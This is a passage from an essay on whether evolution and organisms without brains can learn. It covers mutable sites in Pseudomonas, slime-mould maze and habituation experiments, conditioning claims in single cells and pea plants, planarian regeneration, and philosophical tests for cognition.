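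The careful wording is right, because the repeats contain no information about when the next switch will come. A cell that has them would keep producing mutants at the same high rate even if the researchers stopped switching altogether. The repeats help directly only with making or not making cellulose, but they did have an indirect benefit. Of 91 switches from mat-former to the other type that used the repeats, 19 came with an additional mutation, compared with 10 of 167 switches by other routes, and some of the additional mutations improved growth. The additional mutations were probably more common because a lineage that switches early has time left to adapt in other ways, which doesn't require any information about the future.

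Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found a similar division in self-replicating computer programs. Some populations evolved genomes in which mutations were more likely to be useful, which sped up their adaptation to environments they had met before. In entirely new environments, a higher mutation rate helped instead.

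Evolution stores information only about the past, but that is a weak reason to deny that it learns, because human learning depends on the past too. A driver slows down on ice because she has skidded before, or knows someone who has, and this road resembles that one. Watson and colleagues use a standard definition of a learning system as one that improves its performance at some task with experience, and the bacteria meet it. The driver can also imagine the skid and avoid it, whereas a lineage of bacteria has to produce the mutants before selection can favor the ones that grow.

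It is less clear how often this happens outside a laboratory. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* takes the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product of evolution. That is a fair claim about what can happen, but Barnett and colleagues call their own regime contrived, and they reckon every group would have died out early if survivors hadn't replaced the lineages that failed. They think disease-causing bacteria face similar pressure because immune systems repeatedly force them to change, and those bacteria do have many easily mutated sites of this kind. Recurring change isn't always enough. In the simulations of *The variability of evolvability* (2025), evolvability improved under some conditions and not under others, and the pattern of selection alone didn't predict which.

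### Does all evolution minimise a loss?

Watson and Szathmáry treat learning as something natural selection can do under the right conditions. In *Toward a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, Vanchurin and colleagues (2022) instead start with learning and try to derive replication and natural selection from it.

Their theory rests on seven principles, the first of which is that every evolving system has a loss function, which measures how badly the system is doing. Learning reduces this loss. In biology, low loss corresponds roughly to high fitness. Other principles concern speed. Some parts of a living system change slowly, as genes do over generations, and others quickly, as a cell's chemistry does from second to second. The slow parts gradually absorb information from the fast ones and in return guide them in a way that amounts to predicting the environment. The learning is multilevel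 because the same arrangement recurs from molecules up to populations. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, for example, the number of repeats would be a slow variable and the growth of cells in a vial a fast one.

Critics can object that biology computes no loss function. In a wild population, nothing specifies a right answer or measures the distance from it. By contrast, a program that trains an artificial network compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates the error and adjusts the connections to reduce it. The simulated insects also had an explicit target, and a formula scored them against it. Even with the bacteria, people inspected the colonies and discarded the lineages that failed.

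As stated, this objection is too strict, because a loss function can describe what a process does even if no part of the process calculates it. A marble in a bowl loses height without calculating its height, and the simulated insects improved simply because the model kept mutations that raised fitness and dropped the rest.

But some quantity must then fall, and selection doesn't always provide one. Suppose a species has three kinds of male, and each kind beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors. Whichever kind is common, the kind that beats it spreads, so the population can cycle indefinitely. Each time the population returns to an earlier make-up, any measure of that make-up returns to its earlier value, so it can't have fallen at every step. A defender could reply that the loss function changes along with the surroundings. That may be true, but if biologists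 can choose the function after seeing what happened, they can make any history look like learning. The theory would be easier to judge if someone wrote down the loss function of a real population in advance and checked whether it fell.

### Adaptation without selection

Watson and co-authors (2025) argue that adaptation can occur without natural selection, and so without reproduction or competition. They call this "natural induction".

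Watson and colleagues had earlier described the basic idea using a frame full of weights connected by springs. The springs pull against one another, so no arrangement of the weights relaxes them all. After a shake, the weights settle into an arrangement with less strain than any similar one, though rarely the least possible. If the springs were perfectly elastic, the thousandth shake would leave no less strain on average than the first.

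Real springs also give way slightly under stress, which makes each arrangement a little easier to return to. The weights tend to reach low-strain arrangements from more starting points, so these arrangements occur more often and the springs adjust to them most. Because the springs record which pairs of weights tend to go together, rather than whole arrangements, the system can begin to favour an excellent arrangement that it has never been in, just as the birds could produce a form that none of their ancestors had. In simulated networks of this kind, repeated disturbance leads to better solutions to the original problem, including some that the network would otherwise almost never have found.

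The springs do more than the marble, which settles in the same way however often someone disturbs it. They also do more than Ashby's homeostat, which keeps no record of the settings it has abandoned. If learning is defined as improvement with experience, the springs learn.

It is less clear that the springs adapt, since low strain does not benefit them and counts as a solution only because someone has described the springs as a problem. The idea matters more in ecosystems, where the parts are alive. In models by Watson and colleagues, species change how they affect one another as each evolves for the benefit of its own members. The community can then return to an earlier mix of species when earlier conditions return, even though natural selection acts only within each species and no community has ever competed with another.

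The process can also do harm, because it reinforces whatever happens often, whether or not that is good for the whole. If each individual gains by taking more of a shared resource, the same changes can make overuse more stable. Natural induction is a plausible source of order, but so far the case that it matters in real evolution rests mainly on models.

### Who learns?

If a lineage of bacteria has learned to switch, no single bacterium did the learning, and it is hard to say what did. Some cells may be able to learn during their own lives, but the cells in this experiment inherited their repeats when they formed, and most had divided or died before the next switch.

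The gene network is a better candidate for the learner, since it holds the record. But the connections between a person's nerve cells hold the record of their driving lessons, and we still say that the person, not the connections, learned to drive, because the person took the lessons and got better at driving. By analogy, the learner in evolution should be whatever went through the trials and got better at the task.

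The lineage seems to fit that description, because it lasted through all 80 switches and became better at them. But a surviving lineage has no failures in its own history, because all the failures belonged to lineages that died. If learning by trial and error includes the errors, then the whole group of eight did the learning, and the surviving lineage carries the result.

Kouvaris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their model has no competing lineages, only one average genotype that stands for an entire population, yet it still generalises, and they emphasise that this doesn't depend on selection between lineages. In species that reproduce sexually, lineages are hard even to identify, because each generation mixes the genes of two parents. In both cases the natural choice is the population rather than the lineage.

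Vanchurin and colleagues don't have to choose a single answer, since on their theory learning happens at every level. But this obscures a difference between a population and a rat that learns to press a lever. The same rat remembers the lever and gets the food. In a population, the survivors' genes carry the record of past trials, and the benefit goes to offspring that took no part in them.

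## What can organisms without brains do?

A single cell can sometimes change its behaviour because of what has just happened to it, without evolution over generations. Basal cognition is the research programme that looks for memory, learning and decision-making in cells, tissues and organisms without nervous systems. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes its method as bottom-up. Researchers start with the simplest organisms that show an ability, work out how it operates in them, and then compare more complex ones.

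Many of the results are surprising, but most also have a mundane explanation. That explanation is sometimes right, so the control groups matter as much as the main result.

### How a bacterium finds sugar

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and can't steer. It swims in a fairly straight run for about a second, tumbles on the spot, and sets off in a new random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs towards food lasted longer. Runs away from food were about as long as runs in water with no food gradient.

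That difference is enough to get the cell to the food. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. Each pair of runs then takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back.

To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in the same year that it can do this without comparing the concentrations at its front and back ends. They suddenly mixed bacteria into a solution with more attractant, at the same strength everywhere. Although there was no gradient to follow, the cells briefly swam with hardly any tumbles, as they do when heading for food. The cells must therefore have been comparing the present concentration with an earlier one.

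Biochemists know how bacteria detect changes in the concentration of an attractant. When the attractant binds to receptors on the cell's surface, it quickly weakens an internal signal that causes tumbling. Over the next few seconds, enzymes add small chemical tags to the receptors until the signal returns to its usual strength. The number of tags lags behind the concentration, so it reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier, and the cell tumbles less only while the current concentration is higher than that.

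This is negative feedback, with the usual rate of tumbling as its set point. It also counts as memory, because an internal state records a past condition and affects what the cell does next. But this memory lasts only seconds, so a cell that has climbed the same gradient a hundred times has nothing in its tags that would help it climb faster next time.

### The slime mould in the maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that spends part of its life as a single cell. The cell contains millions of nuclei, can cover 900 square centimetres, and crawls at up to 5 centimetres an hour. Fluid flows back and forth through a network of tubes inside the cell.

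In *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and his co-workers reported that the organism could find the shortest path between two points in a maze. They put food at both points, and the cell withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until one tube remained along the shortest path. They took this to imply that cellular materials can show "a primitive intelligence".

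*Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) makes clear that the slime mould already filled the whole maze when the food was added. It had to get rid of every route except the best one, not discover where each corridor led. People often miss this difference and retell the experiment as if the slime mould had found its way through the maze like a rat.

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, explain how it could do this without any part of it comparing the routes. The more fluid flows through a tube, the wider the tube becomes, and a wider tube carries more fluid. Tubes with little flow shrink. In suitable units, the model has two equations for each tube:

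$$Q = \frac{D}{L}\,(p_1 - p_2) \qquad\qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = |Q|^{\mu} - D$$

Here $Q$ is the flow through a tube, $L$ the tube's length, $p_1 - p_2$ the pressure difference between its ends, and $D$ its conductivity, which rises steeply with its width. The exponent $\mu$ sets how strongly flow widens a tube. The total flow between the two pieces of food stays constant, so when one tube gains flow, others lose it.

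Suppose two tubes connect the same pieces of food. One is 10 cm long and the other 12 cm, but the longer one starts with twice the conductivity. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the conductivities change in rounds. Each tube's new conductivity is its share of the flow in the previous round, raised to the power $\mu$. The table shows the shorter tube's share of the flow.

| Round | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
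|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 56% | 51% | 6% |
| 10 | 59% | 79% | 0% |
| 20 | 59% | 96% | 0% |

When $\mu$ is 1, every round multiplies the ratio of the two flows by 12/10, and eventually only the shorter tube remains, however narrow it was at first. Natural selection changes the shares of two kinds of beetle by the same arithmetic, with fitness in place of shortness. When $\mu$ is 2, only the longer tube remains, because it started wider. When $\mu$ is 0.5, both remain.

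Tero and colleagues found the same three outcomes when they simulated the real maze, where the competing routes differed in length by 7% and 5%. The model therefore guarantees the shortest path only at one exact value of $\mu$. The experiments it was based on showed that flow widens tubes, but not by how much, so we can't tell from them how close the living organism comes to that value.

Solé and colleagues add that the experimenter's maze supplies part of the solution. On an open surface, the slime mould's network spreads irregularly towards food. The maze walls leave the network only a few possible connections, and the flow then settles among them much as current does in a network of resistors. Solé and colleagues call this hybrid cognition because it comes from the organism and the maze together.

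A defender could reply that somebody also built the walls of a rat's maze, but the rat still has to find out which corridors are dead ends, while a slime mould that fills them all doesn't. The slime mould's own contribution is to widen and shrink its tubes, which closes off the longer route, something water poured into the same maze would never do.

Some other mazes require even less. Reid describes one in which food at the centre released chemicals that could spread only along the corridors. The slime mould followed the increasing concentration, which led it along the shortest path.

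Reid and his co-workers gave slime moulds a harder test, which resembles the detour experiments on dogs and chickens. They put the slime mould inside a U-shaped barrier with sugar beyond the closed end, so heading straight for the sugar led into a trap. *Physarum* leaves a trail of slime as it crawls, and it usually avoids places that already have slime. On clean agar jelly, 96% of the slime moulds got round the barrier to the sugar. When the experimenters coated the whole surface with slime beforehand, so that a new trail made no difference, only 33% did.

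Unlike William James's iron filings, which never get round the card, the slime mould usually gets round its obstacle. A single rule, to avoid its own slime, may be enough to explain this. But the trail still works as a memory, even though it lies outside the body, much as chalk marks help a person in a cave remember where they have been.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues put a slime mould at Tokyo's position on a map about 17 cm wide, and food at the positions of 36 surrounding cities. After about 26 hours the slime mould had connected them. Its network was comparable to the real railway in total length, allowing for scale, and in efficiency and resistance to breaks, although a single break would cut off part of the slime mould's network in about 14% of cases, compared with 4% for the railway.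 In some trials the experimenters used bright light, which the organism avoids, to represent mountains and coast.

The same flow rule could account for the Tokyo network. The result interests engineers because it shows that simple local changes can produce a good compromise between cost and safety. It doesn't show that the slime mould solved the railway planners' problem, since the planners also had to consider land prices and passengers.

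### Is it learning or fatigue?

Habituation is a decline in response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* folds its leaflets when something knocks it, but if the knocks continue, the leaflets reopen and stop folding. *Habituation as optimal filtering* suggests that this is useful because a folded leaf gathers less light, so a plant that folded at every raindrop would make too little food.

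A plant that was too exhausted to fold its leaves would also leave them open. Researchers usually rule this out by applying a different stimulus and checking that the leaves respond. In 2014 Monica Gagliano's team repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants a short distance until their leaves stayed open, then shook the plants, and the leaves folded. Researchers may also check that the response to the original stimulus returns after a rest, as it should if the decline was temporary and the plant wasn't injured.

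Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, applied such controls to *Physarum*. Once a day, each slime mould had to cross a bridge of agar to reach food. For some, the bridge contained quinine or caffeine, bitter substances that *Physarum* avoids. At first these slime moulds crossed much more slowly than those on plain bridges, but within days they were about as fast. After two days without the substance, they slowed down again when they met it.

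Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because a tired slime mould should cross more slowly, and these crossed faster. General insensitivity to bitter substances is also unlikely, because slime moulds habituated to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* repeated the quinine experiment and again found habituation, after four days.

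The simplest remaining alternative explanation is chemical. The slime mould absorbs some quinine on each crossing, so a bridge with quinine may no longer differ much from what is already inside the mould. According to the repeat study, absorbed chemicals play a part but are probably not the whole explanation. Over days of training, the tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh, and breaking up the network affected the learned behaviour even though the quinine was presumably still inside. Whatever the mechanism, the change meets the ordinary definition of habituation because it depends on past exposure, is specific to one substance and fades with time.

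### Several ways of avoiding trouble

*Stentor roeselii* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to pond debris and draws in food with beating hairs. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described what it did when he repeatedly released irritating particles near its mouth. At first it bent away. If the irritation continued, it reversed the beat of its hairs, which pushed the particles away. Next it contracted into its tube, and finally it broke loose and swam away.

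This comes closer to James's test than anything the bacterium does, because the cell has several ways to reach the same end and tries another when one fails. Jennings also argued that fatigue doesn't explain the change in behavior, which seems right, since contracting and swimming off take more effort than bending.

In the 1960s two psychologists reported that they couldn't reproduce the sequence, and most specialists stopped believing in it. But they had used a different species of *Stentor*, one that spends much of its time swimming freely. In *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviors in a single-cell eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) went back to the species Jennings had used, released plastic beads near it and filmed the response. Individual cells varied a good deal, which Jennings hadn't mentioned, but the order he described held overall.

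They also found that whether a cell contracted or broke loose was consistent with a fair coin toss. In that case, about half the cells that reach this stage leave at once, a quarter contract once and then leave, and an eighth contract twice and then leave. A cell that behaves this way doesn't need to count its contractions.

The earlier steps could have an equally simple cause. Each puff of particles might add to some chemical inside the cell, and each response might start at its own level of that chemical. The responses would then occur in sequence, much as water rising in a tank with outlet pipes at several heights comes out of the lowest pipe first and then out of the higher ones. The cell would still have several responses available and use them in a sensible order, as Ashby's homeostat does when it steps through its settings. Neither experiment shows that a *Stentor* swims away sooner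 if it has escaped that way before.

### Did *Paramecium* learn to expect food?

Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had regularly come before food. This is associative learning, in which an animal starts responding to a neutral signal because the signal predicts something important. It is harder to demonstrate than habituation because other processes can produce similar behavior.

The most common effect that resembles learning a connection between two events is sensitisation. A person who has had several electric shocks may jump at any sudden noise, even if no noise ever came before a shock. To rule this out, experimenters give one group signals paired with shocks and a second group the same number of signals and shocks, separated in time. If both groups react equally to the signal, the first group hasn't learned a connection.

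A stricter control makes the signal useless as a predictor. What matters is how much more likely the important event is when the signal is present:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{signal}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no signal})$$

Suppose food follows a bell on 4 occasions out of 10 and never arrives without it. Then $\Delta P$ is 0.4, and a dog will usually learn to respond to the bell. If food also arrives in 4 out of 10 similar periods without the bell, $\Delta P$ is zero, and the dog generally won't learn to respond, even though it has experienced just as many pairings.

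In the 1950s the American psychologist Beatrice Gelber tested whether *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria, could learn an association. She dipped a wire into a drop of fluid containing the cells for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third training trial she first coated it with bacteria. When she dipped in a clean wire at the end, more cells clung to it than before training or in an untrained group. A group exposed only to clean wires showed no such change.

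Critics thought that Gelber had left food in the fluid, in which case the cells may simply have been gathering where the food was. Donald Jensen found many bacteria in samples from around the wire after training, and few further away. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the fluid between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline reproduced her result but found that stirring vigorously just before the final test eliminated the effect.

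In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) defend Gelber. They suggest that stirring the fluid spread bacteria throughout it, so the wire no longer predicted food and the cells stopped responding to it. They also quote James McConnell, who studied learning in flatworms and joked that even a well-trained rat might refuse to run a maze after being shaken hard.

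The joke's criticism of the missing control is fair, since nobody had checked what stirring alone does to the cells. The argument about prediction is less convincing, because an animal usually needs repeated experience to learn that a signal no longer predicts food, and here the test came soon after a single stir. Leftover bacteria are a simpler explanation for the result.

Some of Gelber's other findings are harder to explain that way. The cells didn't approach the wire in the dark, although darkness shouldn't stop them from following chemicals released by food. Cells trained with long gaps between trials still responded three hours later, while those trained with short gaps did not. In later work, the response lasted up to 12 hours. Gershman and colleagues conclude that she "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning, but that goes too far while the dispute about leftover food remains open.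 Moving trained and untrained cells into identical clean fluid before the test would be a good way to settle it.

Other experiments with *Paramecium* have had similar problems. In one set, the cells seemed to learn to escape from a narrow tube by swimming downwards. When later researchers repeated the task with *Stentor* and put the exit at the top, the cells still swam downwards more often with practice, so they can't have learned to swim downwards as a way to escape.

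In a 1979 experiment, *Paramecium* cells came to avoid a vibration that had accompanied electric shocks. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the experiment didn't rule out sensitisation. But Gershman and colleagues report that it included a group for which the shocks and vibrations were unrelated, and that this group didn't learn. If they are right, the experiment is among the better results in this literature.

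A newer claim is that amoebae can be conditioned. An electric field normally draws *Amoeba proteus* towards the negative electrode. Experimenters added an attractive chemical on the positive side, and afterwards many of the cells moved to that side even when only the field was present. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* reports that the new behaviour lasted 44 minutes on average, and *Cell Motility and Cancer* gives the total as more than 700 amoebae. Some of the same researchers extended the claim to more species in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (2021). Replication by an independent laboratory would strengthen the case more than tests on further species by the same researchers.

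Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021), in *Where association ends*, reviewed associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms, and judged the evidence from single cells weak or unreplicated. That judgment is reasonable for the record as a whole, but it doesn't prove that single cells can't learn associations, because few people have tested this carefully. A replication can also fail because of its own flaws, as when Reynierse and Walsh tested the wrong species of *Stentor*.

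### Peas in a maze

*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* observes that most disputes about plant intelligence concern how to interpret the evidence. The dispute about the garden pea is over whether the effect exists.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew pea seedlings in the dark inside Y-shaped tubes. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew down one arm for an hour before a blue light came on. The light was in the same arm as the fan for some plants and in the opposite arm for others. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, the fan ran without the light. The experimenters placed the fan so that a plant using it as a cue for the light would grow into one arm, and a plant growing towards where the light last appeared would grow into the other.

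All 19 plants that had no fan on the last day grew towards where the light had last been. With the fan, 8 of the 13 plants in one group and 9 of the 13 in the other grew where the fan predicted light.

The simplest rival explanation is that the fan disturbed the plants and made their growth random. The percentages correspond to 8 and 9 plants, or 17 out of 26, and random growth would match the prediction in 17 or more of 26 plants about once in 12 attempts. The comparison with the 19 other plants is much more striking, but it shows only that the fan changed something on the last day. In a second experiment, most of the plants with daytime training again grew towards the fan, which makes pure chance less likely.

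Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the procedure with more plants. An observer who didn't know how each plant had been treated recorded which way it had grown. The table gives the number of plants with and without the fan on the last day, and the probability of a difference this large if the fan had no effect.

| Training | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
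| Fan and light in the same arm | 13 and 10 plants, p = 0.0027 | 61 and 60 plants, p = 0.335 |
| Fan and light in opposite arms | 13 and 9 plants, p = 0.0017 | 42 and 40 plants, p = 0.387 |

Markel also had to exclude about 40% of his plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. More seriously, even without a fan, his plants had only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that his experiment therefore couldn't test for association, just as Pavlov couldn't have trained dogs that didn't salivate at food. They suspected that light had leaked between his closely spaced tubes.

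In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Markel answered that any stray light was faint and present only while the plants' own lights were on. He found it more surprising that every plant in the original study had grown toward a single hour of light after being lit earlier from the other side. Seedlings of thale cress, a commonly studied plant, have barely begun to bend after an hour.

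Gagliano's team is right that Markel's result doesn't rule out learning in peas, and Markel agrees. But if plants don't reliably follow the last light, the original reasoning also fails, because it counted every plant that grew the other way as a sign of learning. The claim that peas learn still needs a successful independent replication. *Debunking a myth* cites an earlier review of plant conditioning studies, mostly from the 1960s, which found some positive results but none that had been replicated.

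A more recent claim will need the same scrutiny. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly exposed *Mimosa* to two days with light followed by one without. After some weeks, the plants moved more in the dark hours before a day when light was due. An internal three-day rhythm could explain this, so the experimenters also varied the length of the day to test whether the plants were tracking time or the number of light periods. They argue that the plants were tracking the number.

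### Cells that belong to a body

Gelber found that the effects of training last longer when the sessions are widely spaced. The same holds for people, who remember more if they spread their study over several days. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human cells grown in a dish, including one type from kidney tissue. The cells carried an added gene that produced a glowing protein when certain signals became active. Nerve cells also use these signals in forming memories.

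The experimenters gave some cells one 12-minute exposure to chemicals that trigger those signals, and gave others the same total exposure in four 3-minute sessions, 10 minutes apart. The cells with spaced exposures glowed more strongly and for longer, and the difference was still there a day later.

This suggests that part of the spacing effect comes from chemistry that many kinds of cell share and doesn't require a network of nerve cells. But the kidney cells didn't learn in the sense that *Physarum* did on its bridge, because the glow is a laboratory indicator and the cells don't do anything differently as a result. Any signal that briefly stops responding after it has been active would also respond more strongly to exposures with gaps than to one long exposure, whatever the cell used it for.

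Other experiments test whether groups of cells can reach a particular body shape by more than one route. In newts, a cross-section of a kidney tubule normally contains 8 to 10 cells around a central channel. Pezzulo and Levin describe newts whose cells are larger because they have extra copies of the genome. Fewer cells make up each tubule, and when the cells are extremely large, a single cell bends round on itself to form the channel. Joining several cells and bending one are different ways to make the same shape. A sceptic could say that one physical rule about enclosing a space of a certain size explains both cases, but that would have to be tested.

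The most discussed example is the planarian, a flatworm. Planarians have brains, but a piece from the middle of one doesn't, and it can still regrow a head at one end and a tail at the other. Cells hold a small voltage across their outer membranes, and the voltage varies along the worm. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) briefly exposed pieces of planarian to octanol, a chemical that closes the channels between neighbouring cells and so disturbs this electrical pattern. About a quarter of the pieces grew heads at both ends.

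Most of the others became normal-looking worms. But when the experimenters cut these worms again weeks later, in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The treatment hadn't altered the worms' DNA, so some other lasting state must have affected how many heads the pieces grew. The normal-looking worms had an abnormal voltage pattern.

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin (2022) treats such regrowth as an example of basal cognition, in which cells work together to restore a target anatomy. On this interpretation, the octanol changed the target, much as turning a thermostat from 20 °C to 25 °C changes the set temperature without altering the rest of the heating system.

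The experiments show that the tissue keeps a lasting record that affects what it builds, but the record may not specify a target. The simplest alternative is that it works like a switch with two positions. A light switch stays where someone leaves it, but it doesn't contain a picture of the lit room. The voltage may also be only one step in a longer causal chain. Channels between cells carry small molecules as well as current, and biologists can make a planarian grow a head in place of its tail by suppressing a single gene, the gene for the signalling protein beta-catenin. To show that the record specifies a target, researchers would have to change it in several ways and get the predicted anatomy each time.

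Barium blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes, and a planarian exposed to it soon loses its head, which disintegrates. The worm then grows a new head that can live in barium. Pezzulo and Levin stress that the new head differs in the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands, although the worm's ancestors had presumably never met this poison. This looks like an efficient search for a solution, but cells have to deal with disturbed salt levels all the time, and an existing response to those may have been close enough to work.

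### Lyon's definition

Pamela Lyon, one of the founders of the basal cognition programme, proposed a standard for what counts as cognition in *Of what is "minimal cognition" the half-baked version?* (2020). She defines cognition as the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms an organism uses to become familiar with, value and interact with features of its environment in order to survive, grow and reproduce.

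A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets this definition. It detects changes in concentration, treats sugar and poisons differently, and swims accordingly, and its survival depends on the result. *Physarum* meets the definition more fully, though habituation and the slime trail are better evidence than the maze experiment. *Stentor* and *Mimosa* also qualify. Since the definition doesn't require associative learning, a pea could have cognition in Lyon's sense even if it never learns to associate a fan with light.

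The kidney cells in a dish don't meet it on this evidence, because they retain a trace of the past but don't use that trace to deal with anything around them. Planarian pieces are harder to classify. Regrowing a head helps the animal survive, but the number of heads isn't a feature of its environment. Growing a head that tolerates barium fits better, because the worm has to cope with barium in the water.

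A thermostat doesn't meet Lyon's definition, however well it senses and responds, because it isn't an organism with needs. Some philosophers think the definition is still too broad. It also gives different results from James's test of whether an organism can reach one end by different means. *E. coli* meets Lyon's definition with little more than a way of lengthening its runs, but *Stentor* does better on James's test because it can bend, reverse the beating of its hairs, contract or leave.

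## Is there a point at which mechanism ends and cognition begins?

A bacterium has cognition by Pamela Lyon's definition, but many philosophers think a definition this broad describes something other than cognition. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, reports the complaint that anyone who calls plants, slime moulds and bacteria cognitive has either misapplied the word or changed the subject. The philosopher Fred Adams made this complaint forcefully in *Cognition wars* (2018), arguing that biologists who say plants or bacteria learn and decide are either speaking metaphorically or mistaken.

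People who want a firm line between mechanism and cognition draw it in very different places. Three systems discussed earlier help to compare their proposals: a thermostat, the bacterium *E. coli*, and a lineage of *Pseudomonas* that evolved an easily mutated site after being forced to switch between two types dozens of times.

### States that can be wrong

Adams holds that cognition requires representations. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, he says a representation must be about some object or state of affairs, present it under a particular aspect, and be capable of being false.

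The condition about aspects is the least familiar. When the air in a room gets warmer, the average energy of its molecules rises. These are the same thing, so a woman who feels the warmth is also sensing the rise in molecular energy. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules, or even having heard of them.

A thermostat seems to meet one of the conditions, since the position of its switch depends on the temperature. Another condition is that it can make mistakes, and whether it can depends on the householder's purpose. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the thermostat turns off the heater in a cold room. The air around the sensor really is warm, so this is a mistake only if the switch is about the room rather than the sensor. The thermostat clearly fails the condition on aspects, since it can't register warmth and molecular energy differently.

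Bacteria have a better claim to making errors. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed a kind that contains tiny magnets, which line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a cell that follows it reaches the oxygen-poor mud it needs. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the cell may swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. The cell has made an error if its magnets stand for the direction of the mud, but not if they stand for the direction of the magnetic field. Natural selection presumably favoured the magnets because they led to mud, which supports the first reading. But nothing in the cell distinguishes "towards the mud" from "along the field", so bacteria still don't meet the condition about aspects.

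The *Pseudomonas* lineage is in much the same position. If the experimenters stopped the switching, its mutable site would no longer suit its surroundings. One could call that a false prediction, or say that the site is still an accurate record of how often the lineage needed to change in the past.

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to Adams that living tissue has all three features in a basic form. Their main example is a flatworm whose electrical pattern affects how many heads its pieces grow after it is cut. The pattern can differ from the worm's present body, so they call it a representation of a state that doesn't yet exist. This is a reasonable case for aboutness if the pattern does more than act as a two-way switch.

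A treated worm that grows two heads is a weaker case for error, because its cells have followed the pattern correctly. The pattern works like an instruction, which can be unwise or badly carried out but not false. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that cells can misread the pattern, but that would be an error by the cells and would not make the pattern false.

For aspects, they point out that the pattern is arbitrary, since it doesn't contain the forces that shape a head and has its effect only because of how cells respond to it. But an arbitrary pattern doesn't necessarily present something under an aspect. "Water" and "H₂O" are both arbitrary labels, but they present the same stuff under different aspects because someone can use each without realising that they refer to the same thing. A flatworm would need two patterns for the same anatomy that its cells treated differently, and none of the examples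 shows this. The flatworm therefore meets the first condition fairly well, the third only on a generous reading, and the second not at all.

### Do the critics of plant cognition assume what they need to prove?

Failing Adams's test for cognition matters only if the test is a good one. He compares a plant whose leaves fold in the cold with a garage door that stops closing when a sensor detects an obstacle. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo respond with examples of plants whose behavior seems less like the garage door's. One species of mallow turns its leaves during the night to face the coming sunrise, and continues to do so for some days without sun.

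They also describe pea plants whose roots grew in two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. When the steady pot held enough nutrients, the plants grew more roots there. When it held too little, they grew more in the variable pot, a sensible gamble because they would otherwise starve.

Adams said that whether the mallow's anticipation of sunrise is cognitive depends on the mechanism behind it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he confuses an ability with its explanation, since botanists can find out whether a leaf anticipates the sunrise before anyone knows whether it uses representations. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't show that the mallow thinks, because an internal clock could turn the leaves. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also accept that simple rules, such as letting salt override gravity, may explain some of what roots do.

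Adams and Garrison, in *The Mark of the Cognitive*, had earlier tied cognition to acting for reasons. A cat goes to the kitchen because it wants food and believes food is there. Chemistry fully explains how a bacterium reaches food, and they hold that this explanation never refers to what the bacterium's states represent. They don't claim that a chemical explanation alone rules out cognition, since physics might one day fully explain a person too.

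Elpidorou, in *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, objects that Adams and Garrison's argument is circular. To infer that a bacterium isn't cognitive because it lacks reasons, they must assume that cognition requires reasons, which is the claim at issue. They could instead start from the intuition that bacteria aren't cognitive and offer their test as the best explanation of it, but then they would be assuming what Lyon and others dispute.

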